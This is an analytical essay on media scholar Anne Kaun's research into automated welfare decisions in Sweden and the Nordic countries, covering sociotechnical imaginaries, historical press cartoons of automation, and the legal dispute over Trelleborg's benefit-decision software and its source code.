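# Anne Kaun on automation imaginaries in the public sector

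## Kaun's questions and the concepts she works with

Anne Kaun is a professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University in Stockholm. She studies automated decision-making (ADM) in the welfare state. In ADM, a computer system makes all or part of a decision about a person, and it may follow fixed rules or learn from data. FEPS's *Anne Kaun*, a think tank's profile of her, lists her as director of the university's Hub for Digital Welfare Research and of the AI Welfare State, a research cluster that spans seven Swedish universities. Lönnqvist (2025) reported in *The AI Welfare State* that the cluster has SEK 25.7 million for five years from September 2025. Kaun also leads AUTO-WELF, a comparison of automated welfare in eight European countries. According to Södertörn University's *Automating Welfare*, the project focuses on the people involved: software engineers, case workers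 and citizens.

Throughout this work, Kaun asks what people take automation to be. An official, a union economist, a journalist and a benefit claimant may all speak of "the algorithm" and have different things in mind, and Kaun wants to know what follows when one of these understandings prevails. One reason for the confusion is that automated decision-making (ADM) covers very different systems. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg uses a simple decision tree to decide on social benefits. Austria's employment service has software that sorts job seekers into three categories, and developers in Denmark have worked on a score for the likelihood of child abuse. In 2021 Kaun could find few researchers who had studied how such systems are used in everyday office work, and much of the critical research dealt with the United States and Britain.

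How people classify a system also matters legally. Kaun points to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which she reads as promoting a right to an explanation of an algorithm's output and a right to have a human check and correct it. An agency that describes its software only as an aid to an official can argue that a human made the decision.

### The Nordic welfare state and its data

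Denmark, Finland and Sweden share what the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen called a social-democratic welfare regime. *Fostering the data welfare state* (Andreassen, Kaun and Nikunen, 2021) describes this regime's principles as universalism (services and benefits for everyone, not only for the poor) and "decommodified" social rights, meaning that access to care or schooling does not depend on ability to pay. Residents tend to trust public institutions and to accept that these collect a lot of data about them. Authorities file records on health, education, employment, tax and crime under each resident's personal number, so much of the data needed for automation already exists. The records are kept separate, though, and in 2021 the law still prevented a health authority, for instance, from sharing its data with the police.

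Kaun ties automation to new public management, an approach that a number of Western governments adopted after the economic crises that began in the early 1970s. They privatized some public services and brought private-sector routines into others to make them more efficient. An agency that works this way already counts cases, hours and costs, and by those measures software that handles more cases per employee looks like an improvement. A later policy, "digital first", made the digital channel the normal way to deal with the state. Automation depends on this policy because a program cannot process a paper form until somebody has typed it in.

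There are also the national AI strategies, which make confident claims. The Swedish government said in 2018 that it aimed to lead the world in harnessing digital transformation. Finland planned AuroraAI, a network that would connect all its public organizations. The Danish government promised in 2019 that algorithms would secure equal treatment by being "objective, unbiased and independent from personal conditions". Andreassen and colleagues think this faith is naive. They trace it to what the media scholar José van Dijck calls dataism, the belief that data are neutral and that patterns in large datasets reveal how an individual will behave.

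Their Danish example gives some idea of what "objective" can mean in an office. From 2016 to 2018, sixteen municipalities tested a tool for identifying job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. It combined a questionnaire with data such as age, ethnicity, work experience and past benefits. The designers labeled the data "objective" and the job seeker's own account "subjective". Nine municipalities found the tool effective and seven found it stigmatizing, but all sixteen concluded that it could not determine the risk without a social worker's judgment. These are the assessments of the offices that used the tool, and they do not establish whether anyone was treated more fairly. In 2019 Denmark nonetheless passed an employment law that provides for a tool of this kind, with the pilot as its main source.

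In 2020, Kaun and Lina Dencik, a scholar of data and politics at Cardiff University, named the wider development "algorithmic public services". They meant a new welfare regime in which technology companies and programmers enter public administration and officials delegate more and more to complex technical systems. In *Studying social policy*, Gerven discusses their account alongside that of Philip Alston, who, as United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, described technologies that states use to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish". Dencik and Kaun built on his work, but the regime they describe brings new forms of support as well as control.

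Still, in an interview about their UC Press article collection, *Datafication and the Welfare State*, they argued that datafication (turning social life into data) conflicts with the values of solidarity, universal access and decommodification. Their argument depends on profiling. Once an agency scores each person's risk, unemployment or poverty starts to look like a feature of that person, and an individual remedy seems more natural than a collective one. This fits the Danish tool well. It applies less well to a program that uses the same income rule for every applicant, because such a program in some ways puts the universalist ideal into software. Much Swedish automation is of this simpler kind.

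### What a sociotechnical imaginary is

To study the promises, Kaun uses the concept of the "sociotechnical imaginary" from Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology. Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 to describe how nations picture their future through science. In the 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff extended it to companies, social movements and professional bodies, as Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) recount in *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the idea. Her definition in the book begins with "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

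*Collectively held* means that a group shares the vision. An individual's vision can be persuasive, but the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* calls it an imaginary only once other people adopt it and start working to make it real. *Institutionally stabilized* means that organizations have built the vision into things that outlast its first promoters, such as laws, budgets and routines. One example is Denmark's intention to write digitalization into all new legislation. *Publicly performed* means that people act out the vision in public, as when a minister launches a strategy or a municipality shows visitors its new system. *Desirable* means that the imaginary includes a picture of good social life, to be reached through technology. "Faster software" would not qualify because it includes no such picture, but "every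 applicant gets the same fair answer, and social workers have time for people" might.

According to the rest of Jasanoff's definition, advances in science and technology help to bring about the imagined social order, which in turn supports further advances. She calls this mutual shaping co-production. The concept addresses her complaint, quoted from her introduction in the British Society for Literature and Science's review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), that many accounts of technology "still treat the material apart from the social".

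Kaun takes her account of how visions become technologies from the education researcher Ben Williamson. In *Silicon startup schools*, Williamson (2016) describes how people in laboratories and development departments dream up a future, collective effort turns it into a stable, shared objective, and designers use that objective to build technologies that bring the future about piece by piece. One of his cases is P-TECH, a type of American high school that came out of meetings in 2010 between the head of New York City's schools and the chief executive of IBM. The first school opened in Brooklyn in 2011, and by 2015 there were around 40. Williamson treats such schools as prototypes of a Silicon Valley idea of education. He worked mainly from the projects' websites and media commentary, so his evidence is better on what the founders wanted than on what happened in the classrooms.

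Kaun applies the sequence to public administration, where she writes that imaginaries most often materialize as technology pilot projects. These serve as the prototypes, and people run them partly outside an institution's usual norms and policies. The Danish unemployment tool fits that pattern, but its pilot had finished before the government published the 2019 strategy, so the pilot cannot have been based on the strategy. The vision and the system developed together, as co-production would lead one to expect, so it is hard to say how much effect the vision had on its own.

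Mager and Katzenbach (2021), in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, keep Jasanoff's distinction between an imaginary and a passing or partisan idea, but they describe the imaginaries of digital technology as multiple, contested and commodified. Kaun cites them to make the point that people are always negotiating these futures, even those that look settled.

### Mundanization, and what Kaun does with it

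Kaun finds the sociotechnical imaginary, a concept she has borrowed, good for exploring the futures people desire but less helpful for studying struggles over what a given technology is and does. For those, she uses the idea of mundanization from Robert Willim, an artist and scholar of digital cultures at Lund University. In mundanization, people make a complex technology ordinary by stressing some of its aspects and forgetting others. In *The Mundania Files*, Willim (2019) describes how everyday use hides a technology's complexity. He draws on domestication theory, an older line of media research on how households "tame" new devices.

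Willim uses everyday examples, such as the push button, which he discusses in *Vanishing Points*, a chapter of his 2024 book *Mundania*. When buttons were new, people described them as simple and even magical, though they often malfunctioned and caused confusion. As the electrical systems behind them became reliable, people stopped noticing both the buttons and the systems. Someone who presses a light switch in a stairwell sets off a process that reaches back through wiring and transformers to a distant power plant, without needing to think about any of it. This forgetting makes the switch usable, but it is also why hardly anyone asks who controls the rest of the system.

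Kaun applies Willim's idea of mundanization to public agencies and broadens it. Willim describes a mostly quiet process of habit, such as getting used to the feel of a knob. Kaun also includes open argument, in which organizations and courts take part. She is interested in the stage before people stop noticing the technology, when they are still fighting over which aspects of it to remember.

A program might read an application for benefits, compare the stated income with tax records and approve or reject the application by fixed rules. If the staff call it a "robot", people picture a machine doing the clerk's job. They ask about jobs and about whether a machine may lawfully decide, and they tend to forget the humans who wrote the rules. If the managers call it a "support tool", people focus on the responsible official and can easily overlook that she may never have opened this particular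 file. A journalist may call the same program a "public record", invoking the principle of public access, the Swedish constitutional rule, dating from 1766, that official records are open to anyone who asks. People then tend to overlook that most applicants could not read the code if they had it.

All of these people could want the same future, with quick, fair and lawful decisions. The best argument for Kaun's addition is that a researcher who asked only about desired futures might record agreement and miss their dispute over which word to use. The choice of word affects who must answer for a mistake and what an applicant can demand to see.

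She also treats imaginaries as one form of mundanization, one of the ways people arrive at a workable everyday understanding of a new technology. This is more doubtful, because in Willim's account imaginaries evoke what is enchanting and hard to grasp about the digital, while mundanization is how people come to ignore it. Kaun's version works for a word like "robot", which gives the program some glamour and also gives colleagues an easy way to talk about it. It is less convincing for a national AI strategy, since a grand vision of the automated state may make software seem more wondrous, at least for a while.

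### Can a rival definition be an imaginary?

If imaginaries must be stable and collectively held, it is also not obvious that a definition put forward by one journalist or one union can count as an imaginary.

Read strictly, Jasanoff's terms exclude the journalist, at least until others take up the idea and act on it. They do not exclude the union or the municipality, since the Harvard program accepts that companies, campaign groups and expert bodies can have their own imaginaries. A second problem is that "This program is a public record" classifies an object rather than describing a future. The Harvard program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit and less tied to a single issue than policy agendas and problem frames. A definition argued for in a dispute over documents is explicit and tied to that issue, so by this test it is closer to a problem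 frame.

Hendriks and colleagues distinguish established imaginaries from the unfixed visions of individuals and small groups, and point to Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard visions" for those that come from small elites. Only some of these visions spread. In one study they discuss, Swedish plans for technologies that remove carbon from the air had the backing of technical experts and some policymakers, but stayed at the emergent stage because they did not resonate with the wider public.

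The same review weakens Kaun's complaint about the concept, because Jasanoff does allow for conflict. She describes four phases of an imaginary (origins, embedding, resistance and extension), and the Harvard program's *Methodological Pointers* recommends studying controversies to learn about the imaginaries of less powerful people. A narrower version of Kaun's point still holds. Conflicts in that literature are typically between rival futures, such as one with coal power and one without, and both sides know what a coal plant is. In disputes over ADM, the parties may not agree on what the system is.

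In her own answer, in 2021, Kaun sometimes treats the rival definitions as imaginaries and says that imaginaries are multiple, conflicting and unstable. The version of Jasanoff's definition she uses gives this some support, since it also includes visions of resistance to an undesirable future, and a union's warning about unlawful robots could count as one. Elsewhere she is more careful, saying that arguments over definition belong to mundanization and help make an imaginary stable. Unions and journalists matter here because they are "institutions of power" that can push some imaginaries ahead of others.

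The careful strand is the better one, because the other makes imaginaries both a kind of mundanization and its result, and makes the word "stabilized" meaningless. On the careful reading, a rival definition starts as a candidate. It becomes part of an imaginary if people beyond the original dispute adopt it, an institution such as a court or an agency gives it force, and it comes with a picture of a better order, such as an administration whose rules anyone can inspect. A single quarrel over one program can show the candidates competing. To show that one of them became part of an imaginary, a researcher needs evidence from many more people, over years.

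## Swedish press images of automation, 1950s to 1980s

Kaun wrote "Imagining mundane automation" with Lina Rahm, who studies the history of technology and education at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The chapter, published in *Everyday Automation* (2022), edited by Pink, Berg and colleagues, traces images of automation in the Swedish press from the 1950s to the 1980s. It starts from the view that popular media help make a complex technology ordinary, a process Willim calls mundanization.

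Rahm and Kaun object to the familiar story that machines first took over muscle work and are only now taking over brain work, because it makes each step look like the natural successor of the last and leaves out the failures, dead ends and political choices. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, for example, hold that the computer is to a "second machine age" what steam was to the industrial one. The story's order is also doubtful, since Swedish offices were handing clerical work to computers in the 1960s, when robot factories still existed mostly in drawings.

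They take much of this from David Noble's *Forces of Production*, a history of how American metalworking firms automated their machine tools after the Second World War. Numerical control, in which a program prepared away from the machine steers the cutting, won out over record-playback, which recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. Noble thought that politics and institutions, as well as early technical faults, had hindered record-playback.

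Noble imagines an engineer whose new system works only if it closely controls the people around it. The design will probably seem ridiculous if those people are his fellow engineers, but it may seem ingenious if they are factory workers or soldiers and the customer is a manager or the Air Force. In Noble's account, access to power lets engineers dream on a large scale and get their dreams built. Historians who treat the winning machine as the fittest, as if by natural selection, lose sight of the "paths not taken".

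Noble's book had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception". In an exchange with Kuttner in the *New York Review of Books*, James Fallows praised the careful history but doubted Noble's suggestion that automation almost inevitably deprives workers of their skills. Rahm and Kaun's argument doesn't depend on that suggestion, but it does need Noble's link between imagination and power and his advice to look for alternatives that lost.

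### The envelopes at Sigtuna

Their main source is the press-clipping archive of the Sigtuna Foundation, a Christian meeting place and teaching center founded in 1917. As Jarlbrink (2010) recounts in *Historien i tidningsklipp*, the archive began as a teaching aid for pupils who had to write or speak about current topics. From the mid-1920s its staff cut articles from 15 to 25 daily papers, and by 1951 they had 600,000 clippings in envelopes sorted by subject.

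Rahm and Kaun went through the envelopes on social issues, technology, crafts and industry, and economics, which covered subjects such as unemployment, leisure, housework, cybernetics and time studies. The paper clippings can't be searched by word, which is an advantage here because journalists have used "electronic brains", "mathematical machines", "electronic data processing" and "algorithms" partly for different things and partly for the same ones. A researcher who searches a database for "computer" will miss the article about an electronic brain, but an archivist may well have put it in the same envelope as articles about computers. Rahm and Kaun then used what they found to choose keywords for a second search, in the Royal Library's digitized newspapers.

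The archive has its own bias, though. Rahm and Kaun describe the clippings as coming from all the Swedish newspapers, but they came from 15 to 25 titles, in a country that had 235 dailies in 1919. The staff preferred editorials, essays and signed articles to news. Jarlbrink checked the envelopes on fires and found no report of a recent fire before 1967. The staff also did not give priority to pictures, which is a bigger problem for a study of images. By one later description, they kept a picture only if it clarified the text or held the columns together. The digital search makes up for some of this, but Rahm and Kaun do not say how many images they collected or how they chose the fifteen they print.

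### Buttons that push themselves

The Swedish debate took off in the mid-1950s. In 1955 the governing Social Democratic Party and the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO) held a conference called "Technology and tomorrow's society", which newspapers covered extensively. Edy Velander predicted there that computers would relieve people of heavy, monotonous muscle work and of work that tired the brain and nervous system. The speakers traced the word "automation" to a Ford director who had banged his fists on a table and demanded more of it, and they wondered whether he had mispronounced "automatisation".

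The labor movement had little fear of the machines. LO felt no "need to destroy" them, according to *Computing the Nordic Way*, Rahm's (2021) study of the movement's computer politics. Its leaders expected automation to shorten the working day, but they worried that people would waste the free time and wanted adult education to prevent this.

Rahm and Kaun find a "push-button logic" in Swedish press images of the 1950s, in which one press of a button replaces a complicated procedure. A 1956 cartoon is captioned "this is what it will look like when the administration is affected by automation". Rahm and Kaun read it as a joke that makes the technology look safe by showing the state doing what it did before, only with machines. A 1957 cartoon has a warning not to push the button at all, because the machine will take care of itself. An article that year in the national daily *Dagens Nyheter*,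 on the coming problem of spare time, showed a holiday cottage that puts the potatoes on when its owner telephones, and cars with autopilots for long drives.

Factory robots usually appear as workmates. In a drawing from 1959, a worker tells his robot to take it easy when the time-and-motion engineer comes by, evidently to protect the piece rates. Office machines are depicted differently, as in "The electrons march into the modern offices" from 1954, where women and the computer merge into a single unit in what is described as the office dance of the electrons.

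*On the Pending Robot Revolution and the Utopia of Human Agency* (Bodén 2018), an ethnologist's study of the same decade, provides a partial check on this. Bodén found mostly friendly robots in digitized newspapers, but also a picture of a giant one trampling a city, which *Svenska Dagbladet* printed in 1951 beside a reader's letter about "machine dictatorship". So there was fear from the start, but it was fear of being crushed or replaced and had little to do with personal records.

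### Men with drinks, women at the machine

By the early 1960s, one newspaper ran the headline "Automation – is it really happening?" LO now called the computer revolution greatly exaggerated and saw no clear link between new technology and employment. Yet computers were arriving in health care, the police, the courts, employment offices and education.

Illustrators kept drawing industrial settings. In a 1963 drawing by Dick Stenberg in *Dagens Nyheter*, male workers are free to have drinks, apparently alcoholic, while they work. According to a second caption, nobody agrees on what automation is, although everyone feels its effects daily. Rahm and Kaun found no picture of a secretary relaxing while a computer did her job. Women in offices instead appear with their hands on the equipment, as in a 1961 picture of female automation operators, and women in front of computers appear in every decade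 Rahm and Kaun studied. These women clearly do more than press a button, but they are shown neither as freed from work nor as part of an advanced future.

This is the best finding in the chapter, and it seriously weakens the story that automation moved in a straight line from manual to mental work. Automation reached mental work early, but much of that work was done by women and looked routine, so later accounts could overlook it and present the automation of thinking as new. The chapter gives no counts for the pictures, so the contrast between men and women applies only to the selection shown, though it would be fairly easy to test on a larger sample.

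### Registers and the all-seeing eye

During the 1960s the press tended to present computers as neutral processors of information, often with formal diagrams. That changed around the 1970 census. The authorities now stored the results digitally, and the principle of public access let companies request the tapes. A firm could buy the addresses of all newly divorced 27-year-olds above a certain income, for example. In 1970 a Gothenburg paper illustrated the new unease with two men in suits, each holding facts about the other, under the question "What does he know about me?"

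In 1972 *Arbetet* printed a tiny human in the shadow of a huge computer. The cartoonist Ewert Karlsson drew a punched card, the stiff paper card that stored data for the machines, as a pillory with a citizen locked in it. Newspapers also collected mistakes. One report from 1971 told of a father of six who had been in hospital with pneumonia and received a bill for giving birth to a girl. (It appeared in *Hufvudstadsbladet*, which is a Finnish newspaper, and the 1956 cartoon carries a joint credit to a German one. The "Swedish" imagination of automation was partly imported.)

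Rahm describes a 1969 wildcat strike by eight thousand miners at the state-owned company LKAB, who objected to a system for timing their work and carried placards reading "We are not machines!" In the following years, the movement increasingly described computers as a way for managers to watch and compare employees.

By 1980, press images expressed worry about particular agencies. "We are disappearing in the agency's computer", a drawing by Lars Melander in *Dagens Nyheter*, shows citizens turning into data at the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, which had been one of the first agencies to introduce ADM, in the late 1970s. Five years later, *Göteborgs-Posten* showed an all-seeing eye on the new simplified tax form. By then, the Agency for Public Management was using some 300 public and private databases. Still, a 1988 picture compared the computer to the spirit in Aladdin's lamp, whose character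 depends on whoever tames it.

Rahm and Kaun organize this history around two turning points. The first is the backlash of the 1960s, when people noticed that the promised automated factories and kitchens had not arrived. The second came in the 1970s and 1980s, when criticism moved from work to surveillance and privacy. They are loose about dates. They place the first turn at both the beginning and the end of the 1960s, and the second in the late 1970s, although several of their best surveillance pictures date from 1970 to 1974. Both turns are probably better described as long shifts.

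### Did the pictures matter?

The first shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that visions decide what gets built. Kaun elsewhere borrows from Williamson a sequence in which a shared vision becomes an objective and then a technology. The press images did not follow that sequence, since they showed self-cooking cottages more often than computerized population registers, but Sweden got the registers first.

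The mismatch is smaller than it first looks, however, partly because some industry did automate. Bodén retells a 1955 report from a cooperative coffee factory in Gothenburg, where a lone operator in a white coat walked the halls and watched the indicator lights while the machines roasted the beans. The drawings of 1954 and 1956 had already shown automated offices and an automated administration, so the computerized agency did appear in the pictures, though as a minor theme.

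Rahm and Kaun say that automation came to offices first because office employees had much weaker unions than industrial workers. They offer no evidence for this, and it fits badly with the rest of the history. The strong industrial unions were not trying to keep machines out, and Bodén explains that the wage policy of their confederation, LO, pushed companies to invest in more efficient ones. Office staff also had a confederation, TCO, whose magazine printed several of the 1950s cartoons. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* found that American industries more exposed to computer-controlled tools between 1970 and 2010 cut production jobs, but that union members were shielded from the losses. This is evidence about who loses jobs when machines are adopted, not about whether they are adopted. A simpler explanation for Sweden is that the agencies held enormous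 quantities of records, which computers could process.

Noble wrote about engineers with powerful customers, so his theory suggests studying the officials who ordered the computers rather than the cartoonists at *Dagens Nyheter*, who had no say in buying them. Those officials may have had a clear vision of a computerized administration and then built it, but newspaper pictures can't show whether they did. Rahm's more recent work is closer to these officials. KTH's *Publications by Lina Rahm* lists a 2024 conference paper, written with J. Behrendtz, on Swedish civil servants' debates about computers from 1950 to 1970.

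Rahm and Kaun argue that even the critical pictures took further automation for granted. The demand in one drawing for control of the databases assumes that there will be databases, and the only question in the Aladdin picture is who should command the spirit. Rahm and Kaun conclude that such criticism made the technology seem somewhat less magical but left its advance looking natural, and so prepared the ground for more automation. On this reading, the images made it harder to imagine not automating, but did not determine whether the kitchen or the tax office would be automated.

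Bodén's work supports the first half of this. The 1955 conference was the second of three in three years. Employers backed the first, in 1954, and the Workers' Educational Association held the third, in 1956. All three presented technological development as something people had to adapt to. Prime Minister Tage Erlander spoke in 1955 of the need to adapt to the era of automation and nuclear energy, and added, "Incidentally, we have no choice." In Bodén's reading, both hopeful and frightening depictions of robots made humans spectators.

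Rahm and Kaun base their claim that the pictures helped to bring about later automation on Czarniawska and Joerges (2020), who argue in *Robotization of Work?* that popular culture and technology influence each other. In an earlier version, *Robotization* (2018), Czarniawska and Joerges wrote that popular culture "both reflects and shapes social life". They studied it because they believed it affects public opinion more than social science does. They examined famous science fiction, such as the play *R.U.R.* and the film *2001*, but did not measure what audiences took from it. Rahm and Kaun also do not trace any picture to a reader's opinion or an agency's decision. In the 1970s the influence seems to run mainly the other way, from the census and the sale of data to the drawings.

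Some critics went further than the chapter allows. Rahm's earlier article reports calls around 1970 to stop the machines and put a brake on computerization. Adult education associations handed out printed forms that citizens could use to demand to see their records, and Sweden became the first country to pass a law on computerized personal records, the Data Act of 1973. The law regulated the registers rather than abolishing them, which fits the view that critics accepted automation and argued about its terms. The local unions that refused to be "micro-managed" and set out to halt computer projects are exceptions to that view. Rahm returned to one of them in another paper from 2024, which KTH lists with the subtitle "When Section 1050 Stopped Computers".

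## The Trelleborg benefit system and the dispute over what it was, 2017 to 2021

In 2018 the Swedish government said it wanted the country to lead the world in developing and using artificial intelligence (AI). In its national strategy, it tied both competitiveness and welfare to the technology and called for systems that were "ethical, secure, reliable and transparent". In *Sweden*, a 2019 country report for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, the media scholars Kaun and Velkova found that regulation lagged behind what public offices were already doing.

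From July 2018, a new law allowed state agencies to let software make decisions. In municipalities, software could only propose a decision, and a person had to approve it. Swedish municipalities handle social assistance, so automating those decisions had no clear legal basis, even though social assistance was one of the obvious candidates and fit the vision for automation.

For their country report *Sweden*, Kaun and Taranu (2020) wrote to 321 government agencies in November 2019 to ask what they automated. Kaun's (2020) conference slides, *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system*, reproduce the request, which covered all automated decisions that directly affect a person and use that person's data, including robotic process automation (RPA), software that carries out repetitive office tasks by fixed rules. Of the 213 agencies that answered, 15 said they used automated decision-making,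 and most of those meant RPA.

Several agencies wrote back to ask what the term covered. Some counted only RPA, while others included the social media tools they used to communicate with the public. The figure of 15 depends on how each agency understood the question, and it leaves out the municipalities. Agencies also had reasons to automate besides a grand vision. At the Public Employment Service, budget cuts of about 2.9 billion kronor in 2019 led to 1,700 people losing their jobs and sped up automation that the agency had already planned.

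### How the system decides

In 2017, Trelleborg, a municipality of about 46,000 residents in the far south of Sweden, became the first in the country to automate decisions on social assistance. This benefit covers some or all of the cost of housing, food, clothing, telephone and internet for people who cannot pay for them.

AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*, a 2020 news story, describes the procedure. A new applicant meets a case worker in person and then has to reapply every month. If she reapplies online, she enters her income and expenses, and the software compares them with the previous month's. It also fetches data, such as tax statements and student loans, from a database that pools records from seven agencies. The program then works through a decision tree, a set of fixed questions in which each answer determines the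 next, until it reaches a yes or a no. If her situation has changed significantly, it forwards the application to a case worker instead.

An applicant who reports the same rent as last month and no wages might get an answer in less than a minute if the tax records also show no wages. The same decision could previously take two days. If the applicant has just moved in with a partner, a caseworker will probably have to review the case.

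In 2020 Trelleborg's software handled about one in three renewal applications, so the system's common description as "fully automated" fits only that minority of renewals. Kaun and Velkova wrote in 2019 that the software also decided new applications, but Kaun wrote in her 2021 study of the case that case workers processed all first applications.

The municipality cut the number of case workers handling these applications from eleven to three and moved the others to different work. In 2017, 450 people stopped relying on the benefit, compared with about 168 five years earlier.

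That increase can't be credited to the software alone. Trelleborg had also moved responsibility for the benefit from social services to its employment department and started a broad program to get the long-term unemployed into work, and both the municipality and journalists attributed the result to this wider effort. Approving renewals faster would help people find jobs only indirectly, if it freed case workers to help with the search. The comparison also covers only two individual years in one place and doesn't adjust for the labor market or for how many people were on the benefit at the start. A municipality that had reorganized in the same way without buying the software would be a much better comparison.

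### Cheaper, faster and first in Sweden

Trelleborg told applicants on its website that machines could do some tasks more cheaply, quickly and robustly than people. It added that "the robot" carried out every task in the same way as a case worker. The case worker Kaun interviewed was pleased "to be first in Sweden doing this".

The promise of objectivity is the weakest of these. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, interviewed politicians, project leaders and case workers in several municipalities for *Tekniken är den enkla biten* ("The technology is the easy part"), a report on robots in social assistance (Svensson, 2019). She told AlgorithmWatch that municipalities expected a robot to be impartial, but when she asked how they had built theirs, they said it followed the social workers' processes. It could therefore copy any norms already in those processes. Trelleborg's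 assurance that its robot works just like a case worker has the same problem, because the robot would then be only as objective as the case worker. The software does treat applicants equally in one sense, since it applies the same rule to all of them. But the law on social assistance originally told social workers not to generalize, and Svensson thinks that turning the law into code changes what the benefit is.

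Early on, a working group that found it hard to relate to an algorithm spent part of a brainstorming day drawing one on a flip chart, with each person adding a part. The head of administration decided to call the result Ernst, and Trelleborg presented the program under that name as a digital co-worker, much like the friendly factory robots in press drawings of the 1950s. By October 2018, when Kaun visited, the staff had dropped the name. The project leader told her, "There is no R2D2 who walks around the corridor." The staff had trained themselves to say "automated handling", though they still sometimes said "robot".

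The municipality still mentioned robots in its email signature, which carried the slogan "When robots take care of the processing, the municipality takes care of the citizens". Kaun notes that these citizens hardly appear in the project itself. The municipality had filmed and interviewed its staff and invited them to workshops before the programming began, partly to make them feel involved. It did not involve applicants, and Kaun and Velkova found that it had not explicitly told them about the automation either. The two employees Kaun met said the only real change for applicants was that they got their answers sooner.

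### Decision support, robot, code or public record

Kaun's study follows the argument over what this program was. She uses Willim's idea of mundanization to explain why the choice of words mattered.

The municipality called the program *decision support*. The project leader argued that entitlement to the benefit depends mainly on whether the applicant is available for work, that a civil servant makes this judgment, and that every case has an official who is formally accountable for it. The software might settle parts of a case by itself, the project leader said, but "we do not have fully automated decisions". Yet Trelleborg had become famous for having them. The law probably explains some of this discrepancy, because a lawyer would need to hear that a person made the decision, even if people who admired Trelleborg as a pioneer wanted to hear that a machine did.

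If the system is "decision support", as the municipality defined it, applicants still appeal against an official's decision, and that official is responsible for any mistake. The definition also weakens an applicant's claim to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to give people "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, but mainly when no human takes a real part in them.

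The union Akademikerförbundet SSR, which represents social workers among other professionals, called the program a *robot*. In a newspaper article in January 2020, its chair, Heike Erkers, and its chief economist, Simon Vinge, argued that the robot was acting illegally because Trelleborg's own rules on who may decide what did not provide for one. If they were right, no one with the proper authority had made the program's decisions, and applicants could perhaps challenge them on that ground alone. The union had an interest in the matter because the software was doing its members' work, but Kaun and Velkova, who had no such interest, also considered Trelleborg's solution illegal in 2019.

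A case in Gothenburg shows how much the label can matter in court. Charlotta Kronblad describes it in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a collection edited by Vinge and Fjaestad. In 2020 the city used software that placed hundreds of children in schools across the river or otherwise far from home. Kronblad, a parent and researcher, sued. The city replied that its system had only supported human decisions, but offered no evidence for this. The court held that she had to prove that software rather than officials had made the placements. She could not do so because the city had never let her see the algorithm. According to Kronblad, the person who had formally made the decisions had not looked at them.

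The journalist Fredrik Ramel treated the Trelleborg program as *source code*, a text that the municipality owned. He and the union also wanted some part of it to count as a *public record* under the constitutional principle of public access. Public-record status makes the program a matter for the whole public, not only for the applicant and her case worker, but it gives the applicant no new ground of appeal. How much it would help her depends on which part she gets to see.

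### The journalist's request

Ramel, who worked for Swedish public radio, approached the municipality and then the Danish company that had written the software. The company sent him back to Trelleborg, which owned the code. He made a formal request in the autumn of 2019, but Trelleborg refused, saying that the code was a trade secret and not an official document. He appealed, and on February 21, 2020, the administrative court of appeal in Gothenburg ordered the municipality to release it.

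Accounts differ on why the court ordered the release of the source code. In Sweden, a document is official if a public authority holds it and has either received it or drawn it up, and the authority must release it unless a secrecy rule applies. AlgorithmWatch reported that the judges had called the code an official document. Kaun and Taranu wrote in 2020 that it was "fully included in the principle of public access". Kaun said the same in a conference abstract, *Sueing the Algorithm*, and still held this view in 2021. But in *AI*, an essay on bureaucracy, Kaun (2026) says that the court took no clear position on whether source code is a public record and ordered its release because this would do no commercial harm.

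The passage of the ruling that Kaun translated in 2021 fits the later account better. There the court says that the company developed the software for the municipality's specific needs, that the municipality now owns it, and that releasing it would harm no individual. Still, a court that weighs the harm of releasing a document has presumably accepted that there is an official document to release, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The difference matters most for other municipalities, because one that only licenses its software could argue that the ruling does not cover it.

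The data journalism group J++ examined the system's code on behalf of AlgorithmWatch and the weekly *Dagens Samhälle*, according to *Algorithm investigations* (2020), the group's list of its work. The code contained 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently out of use, and the program interacted with other software that was not included. The general decision tree could be sketched with a lot of effort, but nobody could be certain what the rules meant without the data they worked on.

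The files also contained the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people who seemed to have been in contact with the municipality about welfare. These details had apparently been in the code since 2017. Trelleborg had passed *Dagens Samhälle*'s request for the code to the Danish company, and no one checked the material before it was sent out.

### The union's complaint

Vinge wanted something a layperson could understand. In June 2018 he asked Trelleborg how the program reached its decisions. After several meetings and a short film about the process, he settled on pictures of the screens that case workers use, along with the decision tree. He waited for almost a year without hearing back, and in September 2019 he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises public authorities. (Kaun discusses this as one of two litigation cases, but notes that formally it was not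 one, since the Ombudsman can criticize an authority but cannot punish it.)

Vinge's complaint cited a 2018 government inquiry that had adopted the phrase "meaningful information". The GDPR gives the right to such information to the person whose data an organization processes, and Vinge was not an applicant. His legal case was therefore weaker than that of Ramel, who needed only to show that a document existed and was not secret. But what Vinge asked for would have been far more useful to someone whose application had failed. When the code came out, he said that having it changed nothing and that he still did not know what led to a rejection. He has since softened this view slightly. In their introduction to *Algorithmic Rule*, Vinge and Fjaestad call open code "a solid foundation for scrutiny" that does not guarantee transparency by itself, and they propose independent auditors for algorithms.

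It is also unclear what the union got. According to AlgorithmWatch, Vinge received some screenshots and a flow chart after he complained, and Trelleborg considered that it had handed over everything he had asked for. In 2021 Kaun published a picture of the decision tree he had received. In 2026, however, she wrote that the municipality never released the material, and that the Ombudsman sided with the union and called for its release. The earlier accounts are hard to dismiss because one includes the picture. Vinge may have received the tree but never the case workers' screens, which would make both versions partly right. The Ombudsman had not answered by the autumn of 2020, so the outcome Kaun reports in 2026 must have come later.

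### Whom the study heard

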